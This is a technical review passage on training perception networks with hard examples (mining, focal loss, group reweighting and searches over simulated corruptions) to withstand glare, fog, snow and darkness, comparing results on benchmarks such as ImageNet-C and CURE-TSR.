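# Training on hard examples as a defence against natural corruption in safety-critical perception

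## Natural corruption and how robustness to it is measured

A natural corruption is a change to an image that no attacker caused, such as glare on a windscreen from low sun, snow covering half a road sign, blur from a moving camera, or sensor noise in the dark. The neural networks that process camera images in cars, aircraft and robots can fail on such images even when a person can read them easily. One proposed defence is to train the network on hard examples, which are the images, or corrupted versions of images, on which it currently does worst. How well this works compared with simpler kinds of training depends partly on how robustness is measured, because researchers group corruptions differently and a gain on one score may not appear on another.

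### What a perception system does and how it learns

A perception system turns an image into a description of the scene. In classification, the network gives the whole image one label, such as "stop sign". In detection, it draws a box round each object, names the object and gives a confidence score. In segmentation, it labels every pixel with a class such as road, pavement or vehicle. A classifier can only give a wrong label, but a detector can also miss an object, such as a pedestrian.

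Training is much the same for all of them. Given n images x_i with correct labels y_i, it adjusts the network's weights θ to make the average loss as small as possible:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here f_θ(x_i) is the network's output and L, the loss, is a number that grows as the output gets worse. The usual loss for classification is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and about 2.3 when it is 0.1.

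The averaging gives rare conditions little weight. If one training image in a hundred shows a night scene, night scenes make up one hundredth of the terms in the sum, and a network can reach a low average while doing badly on them. Clear daytime scenes dominate the large driving datasets, as Mahin, Das and colleagues point out in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026). Training on hard examples is meant to give more weight to images that the network handles badly.

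### Natural corruption and adversarial perturbation

Much of the research on robustness concerns a different problem, in which an attacker makes a tiny change to the pixels in order to fool one particular network. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, set the two problems side by side. Robustness to corruption is an average over a set C of corruptions, weighted by how often each occurs:

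$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[\,P(f(c(x))=y)\,\big]$$

Adversarial robustness is a minimum over all pixel changes δ smaller than some budget b:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|<b} P(f(x+\delta)=y)$$

Natural corruption such as fog can change every pixel a great deal, but it does not depend on the network. An adversarial change is designed to exploit the network's weaknesses and can be too small for a person to notice. Searching for the worst fog for a network, rather than typical fog, falls between these two definitions, as does much of the work on hard examples. However, robustness benchmarks nearly always use average performance.

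### Where lighting falls among the corruptions

Natural corruptions fall roughly into five groups. Lighting effects include glare, lens flare, shadow, low light, overexposure and flashing lamps such as those of emergency vehicles. Weather covers fog, rain, snow and frost. Blur comes from poor focus or motion, and noise comes from the sensor. Digital corruptions, such as compression artefacts and pixelation, arise when software processes the image. The groups overlap, since images of dark scenes also tend to be noisy.

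The most widely used benchmark, ImageNet-C, has no lighting group. Hendrycks and Dietterich sorted its corruptions into noise, blur, weather and digital, with brightness and fog under weather and contrast under digital. In *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) re-sorted the same corruptions by their source in the imaging process and their visible effect. They moved brightness to illumination and exposure, moved contrast to sharpness and texture, and left fog in weather. They present this as a labelling convention, and other assignments would be defensible. Contrast is a borderline lighting effect because it depends on both the light and the colour of the object.

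The evidence ImageNet-C provides about "lighting" comes mostly from its brightness corruption, which is a narrow test. The benchmark's main corruptions don't include glare, lens flare, cast shadows or night. *MNIST-C* (2019), a benchmark of handwritten digits, borrows its brightness corruption from ImageNet-C and uses it only to make images brighter.

*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) tested segmentation networks trained on clear street scenes on both artificially corrupted images and ACDC, a set of street photographs taken in real fog, rain, snow and darkness. On average, networks that did well on one test also did well on the other, with a correlation of 0.759. The correlation was 0.867 for snow, but only 0.349 between synthetic and real fog, and 0.270 between synthetic brightness and real night. A gain on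 the brightness corruption is therefore weak evidence that a network will perform better at night.

### ImageNet-C, its relatives and the mean corruption error

ImageNet-C applies 15 types of corruption, each at five severities, to the validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. This produces 75 corrupted versions of the test set. Hendrycks and Dietterich varied the corruptions randomly where they could, so each image gets different fog, for example. They also made smaller editions, including Tiny ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C, whose small images require less computation. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues, 2019) applies the same 15 corruptions to detection datasets, producing Pascal-C, COCO-C and Cityscapes-C.

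Both groups prohibit training on the test corruptions. The benchmark is meant to measure how a network performs on corruptions it has not seen, and a network trained on the same artificial snow will look more robust than it is. For tuning, they supplied four extra corruptions (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and colour saturation). Hard-example methods are difficult to reconcile with this rule because they need corruptions to search over. If the search and the test both include fog, the fog result measures robustness to a familiar corruption, and only the other types in the test count as unseen.

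The simplest score is corruption accuracy, the share of correct answers averaged over types and severities. Hendrycks and Dietterich preferred to adjust for the fact that some corruptions are harder than others. They divided a network's errors on each corruption by those of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. With E_{s,c} for the error rate at severity s of corruption c, the corruption error is

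$$CE_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

and the mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 ratios, usually given as a percentage. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100 by construction.

ResNet-50, a common reference network, has a corruption error of 57 for brightness and 80 for Gaussian noise, expressed as percentages of AlexNet's average error rates on the same corruptions. *VITA* (2022) lists those rates as 56.5% and 88.6%, so ResNet-50 gets about 32% of brightened images and about 71% of noisy ones wrong, compared with 24% of clean ones. Its mCE is 76.7.

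A network can lower its mCE by becoming more accurate on all images, clean or corrupted. To separate that from robustness, Hendrycks and Dietterich also computed a relative version, which first subtracts each network's clean error from its corrupted error. On this measure ResNet-50 scored 105, slightly worse than AlexNet, even though its clean error was little more than half as large. Michaelis and colleagues did the same for detectors by dividing average performance under corruption by clean performance. One standard detector kept 60% of its performance on Pascal-C but only 33% on Cityscapes-C, whose street scenes contain many small objects.

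Scores have improved greatly since 2019. *Accessing Vision Foundation Models via ImageNet-1K* (2024) gives an ImageNet-C error score of 31.4 for a large version of DINOv2, a network pretrained on 142 million images. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that DINOv2's successor was the most robust of the models compared. A training method that helped ResNet-50 may improve networks like these much less.

Two mCE scores are comparable only if they use the same corruptions and the same reference network. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) uses the formula with 49 corruptions and a different baseline, so its best model's 62.9 on one test cannot be compared with a 62 on ImageNet-C. Severity levels are also inconsistent. Becker and colleagues measured how far each corruption moved an image from the original and found that equal levels often meant very different amounts of damage. For colour saturation, level 3 was milder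 than level 1 on a learned measure of visual difference.

### CURE-TSR for traffic signs

Work on driving often uses CURE-TSR (Temel, Kwon and colleagues, 2017), a dataset for traffic-sign classification. It covers 14 types of sign under 12 conditions, each at five levels of severity, with 3,334 test images for every condition and level. Unlike ImageNet-C, it has three separate lighting conditions: darkening, overexposure and shadow. The other nine include rain, snow, haze, a dirty lens and two kinds of blur.

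The images come partly from video shot in Belgium and partly from a game engine. Temel and colleagues added the conditions to both with visual-effects software, so the snow is simulated even in the images from real video. The full set has 2.2 million images, but many show the same sign under different effects, and the signs in the main experiments came from only 49 video sequences.

Their first results show that different lighting changes can affect accuracy very differently. At severe levels, overexposure reduced every baseline method's accuracy by at least 27%, while darkening reduced it by a few percent at most. This is because the methods rescaled each image's pixel values before classifying it, which undoes most of a uniform darkening but cannot restore detail that overexposure has washed out.

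CURE-TSR is still in use. Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2026) compared training methods on its snow and rain conditions in *From Snow to Rain*. *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (2026) introduced a newer alternative, TS-1M, a large dataset of signs from around the world.

### Calibration error

Accuracy does not measure whether a network's confidence is a useful warning of errors. A car could rely more on radar or slow down when its camera network's confidence is low, but this helps only if confidence falls when accuracy does. A network is well calibrated if, among 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 are correct.

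Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, used what has become the standard measure, the expected calibration error. It sorts n predictions into M bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence, weighting each bin B_m by its size:

$$ECE = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\,acc(B_m) - conf(B_m)\,\big|$$

Suppose a network makes 100 predictions at confidence 0.9, of which 70 are right, and 100 at confidence 0.6, of which 60 are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.2 and 0, so the calibration error, which is their average, is 0.1. Because the formula takes absolute values, the error does not show whether the network was too confident or too cautious. Guo and colleagues found that the deep networks of their day were mostly too confident, but *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found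 that some later families of networks were both accurate and well calibrated.

Calibration error can stay low even when a detector misses many objects, because it covers only the boxes the detector draws. A missed pedestrian has no box and so no confidence to check. Mahin and colleagues trained five detectors on clear daytime scenes and tested them on the real fog, rain, snow and night scenes of ACDC. For the smallest detector, YOLOv8n, calibration error was 0.016 in clear weather and 0.014 at night, although its detection score fell by 57.5%.

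### Why average accuracy is not enough for safety

The same experiment shows how averages can hide the dangerous cases. Averaged over the four conditions, the detector YOLO11m kept about 75% of its clear-weather score, but the score did not fall at all in fog and fell by 54% at night. Within the night images, the loss was 22% for cars and 91% for trucks, although the truck figure is rough because the night set contained only 22 trucks. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* that mild corruption sometimes raised accuracy while making the underlying predictions less reliable.

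The direction of an error also matters for safety, because braking for nothing and failing to brake can cause different accidents. In *Task-Aligned Stability Analysis of Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving Hazard Detection*, Richards (2026) counted the two kinds of error separately. He used CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text, on 2,000 road scenes. For each scene, he took the highest score among descriptions of hazards ("a cyclist in the lane") and subtracted the highest score among descriptions of safe roads. He classified the scene as hazardous if the result was positive. He then corrupted the images in seven ways, at five severities, and recorded how often the classification changed.

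| Corruption | Verdicts changed | Hazard suppressed | False alarm raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 24.2% | 20.1% | 4.2% |
| Occlusion | 17.8% | 2.5% | 15.3% |
| Gaussian blur | 16.2% | 13.5% | 2.7% |
| Low light | 15.4% | 12.0% | 3.4% |
| JPEG compression | 10.8% | 10.2% | 0.7% |
| Fog | 10.8% | 5.1% | 5.8% |
| Downsampling | 5.9% | 4.1% | 1.8% |

A single robustness score would not show whether a corruption causes missed hazards or false alarms. Fog and JPEG compression changed the same number of verdicts, but compression caused twice as many missed hazards. Low light and motion blur also mostly caused missed hazards, while occlusion mostly caused false alarms.

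Richards compared each verdict with the model's own verdict on the clean image and had no independent record of which scenes were hazardous. The percentages are therefore not error rates, let alone accident rates, and some of the "suppressed" hazards may have been false alarms to begin with. CLIP with a dozen short descriptions is also far simpler than a real car's perception system. The method of counting does carry over, and any test of a training method could adopt it.

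### Three meanings of "hard example"

In its oldest sense, a hard example is a recorded image on which the current network has a high loss, such as a photograph of a sign in deep shadow that the network keeps getting wrong. Hard-example mining picks such images out of the data or gives them more weight. It can use only images that a camera has already captured, and the loss alone does not show whether shadow, an odd angle or a wrong label made an image hard.

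The other two senses involve corruptions made by software. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues write a corrupted image as G(x, z), where G is a program or a trained network that adds the corruption and z is the nuisance parameter, the number or vector that sets, for instance, how dense the snow is. Random augmentation draws one z and trains on the result, hard or not. Worst-of-k selection draws several, ten in their experiments, and keeps the version with the highest loss, so its hard example is merely the worst of a small sample. An optimised corruption comes from a search that changes z step by step in whatever direction raises the loss:

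$$\max_{z}\; L\big(f_\theta(G(x,z)),\, y\big)$$

Adversarial training runs a similar search, usually by projected gradient descent (PGD), but it changes the pixels directly, with no constraint to keep the result looking like weather or light. An optimised corruption relies on G for that constraint. If G renders snow poorly, the search may settle on rendering flaws that never appear in real camera images.

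## Selecting hard examples from recorded images

The most direct way to obtain hard examples is to search recorded images for them. If a few minutes out of many hours of driving show low sun in the lens, a high loss can help to find those minutes. Most methods for doing this come from work on a different problem, the rarity of certain objects or groups in the training data, and their inventors tested them on uncorrupted images. They are still relevant here because methods that search over artificial corruptions also rank candidates by loss.

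### Online hard example mining

A detector examines many regions of each image, and nearly all of them contain only background. *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining* (Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick, 2016) reports up to 100,000 background regions per object for older detectors that slid a window across the image, and about 70 per object for later designs. Since the 1990s, researchers had dealt with this imbalance by training a detector, running it over more images, adding its false alarms to the training set and training again. This is slow with deep networks, because training stops during each search for false alarms.

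Online hard example mining, or OHEM, moves the search inside each training step. In the detector that Shrivastava and colleagues used, a step runs as follows:

1. Take two images and compute a feature map for each, which all the regions in that image share.
2. Run the last layers of the network on every candidate region, about 4,000 in all, and compute each region's loss.
3. Sort the regions by loss. Where two overlap heavily, drop the one with the lower loss, so that one difficult spot does not fill the list.
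4. Keep the 128 regions with the highest loss and update the weights on those alone.

The next step ranks examples with the updated network, so the ranking is always current. The extra scoring raised the time per step from 0.57 to 1.00 seconds for the larger of the two networks.

OHEM raised mean average precision (mAP) from 67.2% to 69.9% on PASCAL VOC 2007, a detection test with 20 kinds of object, and from 19.7% to 22.6% on the harder COCO dataset. mAP rewards a detector for finding objects and penalises false alarms. Training on all the regions at once reached 68.7% on VOC, so dropping the easy ones added 1.2 points beyond the benefit of using more regions. The VOC score for bottles rose from 37.8% to 46.5%, but the score for aeroplanes fell from 74.6% to 71.2%. Shrivastava and colleagues did not test the detector on corrupted images.

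OHEM ranks regions within the images that training draws, but it does not increase how often training draws images of rare conditions such as night. A method has to rank or weight whole images to do that.

### Focal loss and the share of the gradient

OHEM ignores easy examples completely. Focal loss, which Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, introduced, keeps every example but shrinks the loss on those that the network already gets right. If p is the probability that the network assigns to the right answer, then

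$$FL(p) = -(1-p)^{\gamma}\,\log p$$

With γ = 0, focal loss is ordinary cross-entropy. With γ = 2, the value that worked best for Lin and colleagues, an example with p = 0.9 keeps 1% of its ordinary loss, and an example with p = 0.2 keeps 64%.

Training follows the gradient of the loss, so the gradient shows the effect more directly. Take a yes-or-no classifier, and let z be its output before conversion to a probability. The size of the gradient at z is 1 − p for cross-entropy, and for focal loss it is

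$$\left|\frac{dFL}{dz}\right| = (1-p)^{\gamma}\,\big(1-p-\gamma\,p\log p\big)$$

Suppose that 995 of 1,000 training images are easy, with p = 0.99, and five have glare, with p = 0.2.

| Loss | Gradient per easy image | Gradient per glare image | Total, easy | Total, glare | Glare share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.01 | 0.80 | 9.95 | 4.00 | 28.7% |
| Focal, γ = 2 | 0.000003 | 0.92 | 0.003 | 4.62 | 99.9% |

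Cross-entropy already gives the glare images, which are 0.5% of the data, about 29% of the total gradient magnitude. Focal loss raises this to over 99%, almost entirely by removing the contribution of the easy images. Both shares depend on how easy those images are. If the network gave their correct class a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.99, the glare share would be 4% under cross-entropy and 62% under focal loss. These figures do not measure how much the network learns from each image, because they add up magnitudes at the output, and real gradients can point in different directions and partly cancel.

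Focal loss also gives large gradients to mislabelled images. If the network gives an image's wrong label a probability of 0.01, the gradient is 1.06, which is larger than that of a glare image. Many statistical methods give less weight to outliers for this reason, and Lin and colleagues note that focal loss does the opposite. The network may also memorise mislabelled images.

Lin and colleagues designed focal loss for detectors that score about 100,000 locations per image. In their comparison, it reached 36.0% average precision on COCO, against 32.8% for the best of several OHEM settings. To see where the effect came from, they computed a trained detector's loss on about 10 million background regions and 100,000 object regions. Raising γ concentrated the background loss on a small number of hard regions but had little effect on how the loss was spread among the objects.

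That detail matters for glare and darkness because a pedestrian in glare is an object region. The benefit Lin and colleagues measured seems to come mainly from ignoring easy background, which gives little reason to expect better detection of objects in bad light. They also did not test any corruption.

### Reweighting by group

If the recorded images carry labels for the conditions in which the camera took them, training can give weight to whole conditions. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, minimises the average loss of whichever group is currently worst:

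$$\min_\theta\; \max_{g}\; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} L\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here n_g is the number of training images in group g. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, developed a practical algorithm for this. It keeps a weight for each group. At each step it draws an example from some group, multiplies that group's weight by exp(η × loss), where η is a small step size, and rescales all the weights to sum to one. It then updates the network, scaling the update by the group's weight. Suppose day and night images start with equal weights, their losses stay at 0.1 and 1.1, and η is 0.1. After ten updates to each group's weight, night has about 2.7 times the weight of day.

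Sagawa and colleagues based their groups on misleading cues, not weather or lighting. Their Waterbirds dataset places photographs of birds on land or water backgrounds. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land, so a network can do well on average by looking at the background. Standard training reached 97.0% accuracy on average but 63.7% on the worst group. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy to 91.4% but lowered the average to 93.5%. Sampling the groups equally raised worst-group accuracy to 88.0%, so most of the gain on this dataset did not require adaptive weights.

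Group DRO can fail when the network is large enough to fit every training image, because all the group losses then approach zero, leaving the algorithm nothing to correct. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, group DRO and standard training both reached 41.1% accuracy on the worst group when Sagawa and colleagues trained to convergence with ordinary settings. With a much stronger penalty on large weights, which stops the network from fitting the data perfectly, group DRO reached 86.7% and standard training 37.8%. The same problem can affect any method that relies on training loss, because a night image the network has memorised no longer counts as hard.

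Nguyen (2022), in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, notes that group distributionally robust optimization needs a group label for every training example and can overfit small groups. Images taken at night may be labelled by their timestamps. Images with glare usually have to be collected more deliberately, as in GLARE, a dataset of traffic signs photographed in sun glare.

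### Just Train Twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, avoid labelling the training set by using the network's own mistakes. They first train an ordinary network for a limited number of epochs (passes through the data) and collect every training example that it gets wrong. This is the error set E. They then train a second network in which each of those examples counts λ times:

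$$\min_\theta\; \lambda\sum_{i\in E} L\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big) + \sum_{i\notin E} L\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)$$

The first network's training must stop early, because with enough training it would make no mistakes and E would be empty. On Waterbirds, stopping after 40 to 60 epochs worked well. The table gives accuracy from Liu and colleagues' own runs.

| Training | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
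|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.3% | 72.6% | 95.6% | 47.2% |
| Just Train Twice | 93.3% | 86.7% | 88.0% | 81.1% |
| Group DRO | 93.5% | 91.4% | 92.9% | 88.9% |

Across these datasets and two language tasks, Just Train Twice closed 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between standard training and group DRO. On CelebA, it lost more average accuracy than group DRO did.

Liu and colleagues found that the worst group on Waterbirds was over-represented in the error set, making up 19% of it but only 1.2% of the training images, although most of the errors came from other groups. When they replaced every image in the error set with a random image from the same group, worst-group accuracy barely changed, from 86.7% to 86.0%, so the mixture of groups mattered much more than the particular images. If the same is true of weather and light, mining may be mainly useful for revealing that a network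 is weak at night. Training on ordinary night images could then work about as well as training on the hardest ones.

Liu and colleagues also tried refreshing the error set during the second round of training. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 88.6% with a refresh every 50 epochs, but 77.1% with one every 10. A related method, which reselects the highest-loss examples at every step, reached only 75.9%, and its selection swung between groups as training went on. OHEM also refreshes its selection at every step, but it chooses among regions in the current images, so the result may not apply to it.

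The method still needs some group labels. Liu and colleagues chose settings such as λ by checking worst-group accuracy on a labelled validation set. When they tuned for average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA, lower than standard training achieved when tuned with those labels. The validation set can be small, and 119 images were enough on Waterbirds, but someone has to know in advance to check conditions such as night or glare. Liu and colleagues left other kinds of change in the data to future work.

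### Evidence from landing systems and corruption benchmarks

There is little direct evidence that selecting hard recorded images improves accuracy on corrupted images. The papers on OHEM, focal loss, group DRO and Just Train Twice did not measure it. Of three later studies on aircraft landing or robustness testing, one did not test corruption, one tested simulated darkness but did not use hard examples, and one measured corruption error but used its hard images only to choose which corruptions to train on.

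The study without corruption, *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026), is about runway detection. The researchers built a dataset of about 110,000 images of landing approaches from flight simulators and satellite maps. They defined a normal range for the aircraft's position and attitude, and a "near-boundary" band just outside it. They then trained two copies of the detector YOLOv8, one to find only the runways for which the aircraft was in the normal range, and the other to find near-boundary runways as well.

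With near-boundary cases included in training, the detector found 7,808 of the 8,178 near-boundary runways, up from 4,632. On runways in the normal range, mAP fell from 0.697 to 0.627. Much of this drop may come from the scoring, which counted correctly detected near-boundary runways as false alarms. On an adjusted score that accepts such detections, the two models were almost equal, at 0.688 and 0.698. Bougacha and colleagues selected the extra cases by geometry, not loss, and used only optimal weather, so the result does not show whether the extra cases help in fog or glare.

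The drone study does include a lighting effect. Rasul and Yoon (2026), in *Bayesian Data Augmentation for DNN Retraining with Binomial Outcomes*, repeatedly retrained a helipad detector, using the results of simulated landings to guide each round. They adjusted two settings, which control how strongly training varies the size and brightness of the images, rather than selecting images on which the detector had failed. For each pair of settings, they trained a detector and tested it in ten landings from random positions. A landing counted as successful if the drone came within 4 metres of the pad's centre horizontally and 3 metres vertically. They then used a statistical model of the success rate to choose the next pair of settings.

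The search ended with an estimated success rate of 0.87 for a clear noon (95% interval 0.75 to 0.95) and, tuned separately, 0.82 for a clear night (0.70 to 0.91). In both cases the first estimate after the initial trials was higher, at 0.93, but much less certain. Rasul and Yoon switched off the detector's usual random augmentation and did not compare their tuned settings with it. The experiment therefore shows that a detector tuned for simulated darkness can land a simulated drone fairly often, but it does not show that choosing data by failure works better than random augmentation.

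The strongest evidence on corruption comes from *A Validation Strategy for Deep Learning Models* (2025), in which Nuhu, Kebria and colleagues look for fragile training images, which a network classifies correctly but misclassifies after a small disturbance. They make 50 copies of each image with random pixel noise. A copy scores zero if the network still classifies it correctly, and otherwise scores the probability the network assigns to its wrong answer. They then rank the images in each class by their average score across the copies.

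Nuhu and colleagues then apply the 15 standard corruptions to the most fragile images and note which type in each category does the most damage. For one small network trained on CIFAR-10, these were frost, contrast, glass blur and Gaussian noise. Finally, they retrain on the whole training set. They add the chosen corruptions to AugMix, a random augmentation method that blends simple image operations, and include adversarial images made with PGD.

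On CIFAR-10-C, the small network's average error was 31.6% with standard training, 15.6% with AugMix and 10.9% with the new method. Clean error stayed between 6.1% and 6.5%. However, the chosen corruptions were also in the test, which Hendrycks and Dietterich prohibit, and they appear to account for most of the gain. When Nuhu and colleagues trained another network, a Wide ResNet, with the adversarial images but without the chosen corruptions, its error was 11.4%, compared with 11.2% with AugMix alone and 9.0% with the full method.

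Some of the benefit extended to corruptions absent from training. For example, adding Gaussian noise also reduced errors on the other noise types. On CIFAR-100-C, a version with 100 classes, the small network got worse at motion blur and defocus blur, possibly because training on glass blur biased it towards very local distortions. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the full method had lower average error than AugMix for both networks tested, but the differences were not statistically significant.

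The study also does not show whether the fragile images were necessary. Nuhu and colleagues did not repeat the procedure with randomly chosen training images, which might have pointed to the same four corruptions. Their selection method may also be poorly suited to lighting, since it finds images that are sensitive to pixel noise. Brightness was the only corruption under which the fragile images were not harder than ordinary test images, perhaps partly because the network had already trained on the original versions. Brightness also did the least damage of the 15 corruption types, so the procedure never selected it for extra training.

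Two related methods select images by how easily the network's output changes, but for other purposes. To reduce the computation needed for adversarial training, *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) measures how much the output changes when an image is altered in ways that should not affect its label, and uses the result to choose which images receive PGD perturbations. *Experimental and Numerical Investigations on Robustness* (2023), a study of medical CT scans, describes a training loop that uses noise closer to natural corruption. Each round adds realistic simulated noise to the scans, keeps the noisy versions that change the network's output, and retrains the network on them.

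## Generating hard examples by searching over corruptions

Mining can find only the glare and fog that a camera has recorded. If a program can add such effects to clear images, training can include a search for the versions that the current network gets wrong. The methods differ in how thoroughly they search and in what they search over, which ranges from two numbers to more than two million network weights.

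### The shared objective

Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, wrote the goal as a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{z\in Z}\; L\big(f_\theta(G(x,z)),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Z is the set of values allowed for z, the nuisance parameter of the corruption G. For each image, the inner maximum picks the corruption that gives the current network the highest loss. The outer minimum adjusts the weights θ to reduce that loss. Adversarial training is the special case in which G(x, z) = x + z and Z contains only tiny pixel changes. For a neural network, neither part can be solved exactly in practice, so every method approximates the maximum.

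Training on the worst case can also help on benchmarks, which measure average performance. The maximum loss over Z is never lower than the average loss over any mixture of corruptions in Z, so a network with a low worst-case loss also has a low average loss, as long as Z contains the corruptions it will encounter.

Calian, Stimberg and colleagues (2021), in *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations*, made this precise for a two-class problem. They assume an ideal learner with unlimited data and a search that always finds the maximum. Let γ be the share of images so close to the border between classes that an allowed corruption might change their correct label, and let α be the share of future corruptions that Z covers. The error rate is then at most

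$$\gamma + (1-\alpha)$$

With γ at 2% and α at 90%, the bound is 12%. If G cannot produce lens flare, the bound offers no protection against it, no matter how thorough the search is.

### Hand-written and learned corruptions

For some corruptions, a programmer can write G directly. If G rotates an image, z is an angle. If G changes the background colour of a handwritten digit, z is three numbers for red, green and blue. If G adds a spotlight, z could hold its position, width and brightness. Each number has a physical meaning, so an engineer can decide how far the search may change it.

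Snow and rain are much harder to write as formulas. Robey and colleagues learned them from photographs with MUNIT, an existing method for translating images from one style to another. It needs two collections of unlabelled images, such as traffic signs in clear weather and traffic signs in snow, which need not show the same signs. An encoder network splits each image into a content code, which describes the sign, and a nuisance code, which describes the conditions. A decoder network builds an image from a content code and any nuisance code, while another network learns to distinguish the results from real snowy photographs. After training, z is the nuisance code. They used a code of two numbers for small images of digits and eight for ImageNet, with each number between −1 and 1.

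None of the eight numbers in a learned z need correspond to a fixed property such as the density of snow, and no limit on them guarantees a believable picture. The classifier's accuracy also depends heavily on the quality of the generator, as Robey and colleagues showed with SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. They trained a generator to raise contrast, saved copies of it during training, and trained a classifier with each copy. The earliest copy, saved after 10 steps, produced random noise, and its classifier did about as well on high-contrast images as one with standard training, which reached 55.9% accuracy. Accuracy rose as the generator improved. In the main experiment on the same task, worst-of-k selection with a fully trained generator reached 74.3%.

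A generator can be useful beyond the images it learned from. Robey and colleagues trained one on CURE-TSR signs with no haze and with haze at level 2, then tested a classifier trained with it on haze at level 5. It classified 70.1% of images correctly, compared with 47.5% for a standard classifier trained on labelled haze images at level 2. They also learned a darkening effect from German traffic signs and applied it to CURE-TSR. Accuracy on dark signs was 47.6% with standard training, 73.0% with worst-of-k selection and 72.4% with random draws, so nearly all of that gain came from the generator rather than from selecting hard examples.

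The generator has to see a corruption to reproduce it, so these results don't cover unseen corruptions. Nor does the ImageNet-C experiment, in which Robey and colleagues learned each corruption from ten classes of image, then trained and tested a classifier on fifty others. Random draws alone raised accuracy on the brightness corruption from 26.9% to 53.0%. The comparison with AugMix is unreliable because AugMix's reported accuracy on brightness was 0.56%, well below the 2% expected from guessing among fifty classes.

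### Three ways to approximate the maximum

Given a generator, Robey and colleagues tried three ways to choose z. The rest of the training step is the same for all of them:

```
for each batch of images x_j with labels y_j:

    choose z_j for every image, by ONE of these:

      random draw:      z_j = a random point in Z

      worst-of-k:       draw k random points in Z
                        z_j = the point with the highest
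                              loss L(f(G(x_j, z)), y_j)

      gradient search:  z_j = 0
                        repeat T times:
                            g   = gradient of the loss with respect to z_j
                            z_j = z_j + step * g
                            if z_j has left Z, move it back to the edge

    update the weights of f to reduce the sum over the batch of
        L(f(G(x_j, z_j)), y_j)  +  lambda * L(f(x_j), y_j)
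```

The last term keeps the clean image in training, with a weight lambda between 0 and 1. Gradient search is PGD applied to z, and it requires G to be differentiable. The other methods only need to run G, so G can be any rendering software.

The table lists the work per batch for the corrupted images only. The clean images add one forward and one backward pass through the classifier to each row.

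| Method | Robey and colleagues' name | Passes through G | Passes through the classifier | Cost grows with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | MDA | 1 forward | 1 forward, 1 backward | – |
| Worst-of-k | MRT | k forward | k forward, 1 backward | k |
| Gradient search | MAT | T + 1 forward, T backward | T + 1 forward, T + 1 backward | T |

Martínez-Martínez and colleagues timed the methods with k and T both set to 10. Gradient search was slowest, followed by worst-of-k selection and random draws. Even random draws took longer than adversarial training with ten PGD steps, probably because the classifier had only four layers and the generator was much larger. The extra computing time needs a clear benefit to justify it, but on the heaviest snow the three methods scored within half a point of one another.

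They also tested two hybrids, which start the gradient search from a random draw or from the worst of k draws. The compute for the second is k + T. Varying the starting point makes sense because a search that always begins at z = 0 may find similar corruptions for many images.

Robey and colleagues' text describes worst-of-k selection as choosing the worst z for each image, as in the pseudocode above. Their own pseudocode instead draws k sets of z, with one z per image in the batch, and keeps the set with the highest total loss. This could make a large difference, because easy and hard draws largely cancel out within each set. If an image's loss is roughly normally distributed across draws with standard deviation s, choosing the worst of ten draws for each image raises the average loss by about 1.54s. Choosing the worst of ten sets for a batch of 64 raises it by only about 0.19s, which is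 hardly different from random augmentation.

Robey and colleagues also varied the amount of searching, again on house numbers, using a generator that brightens dark images. Depending on the method, k in the table is the number of gradient steps, the number of draws to choose from, or, for random draws, the number of corrupted copies of each image in training.

| Method | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 20 | k = 50 |
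|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draws | 81.7% | 81.1% | 81.1% | 80.3% | 79.7% |
| Worst-of-k | 81.2% | 81.7% | 82.6% | 83.2% | 82.5% |
| Gradient search | 81.9% | 75.6% | 75.7% | 79.9% | 76.3% |

When k is 1, worst-of-k selection and random draws are the same procedure, so the half-point gap between them roughly indicates how much results vary by chance. Choosing the worst of 20 draws raised accuracy by 2 points. Additional gradient steps lowered it by 2 to 6 points, although they should find harder examples. A more thorough search is therefore not always better, even on the corruption the generator was built to reproduce.

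### MaxUp and the worst of several random copies

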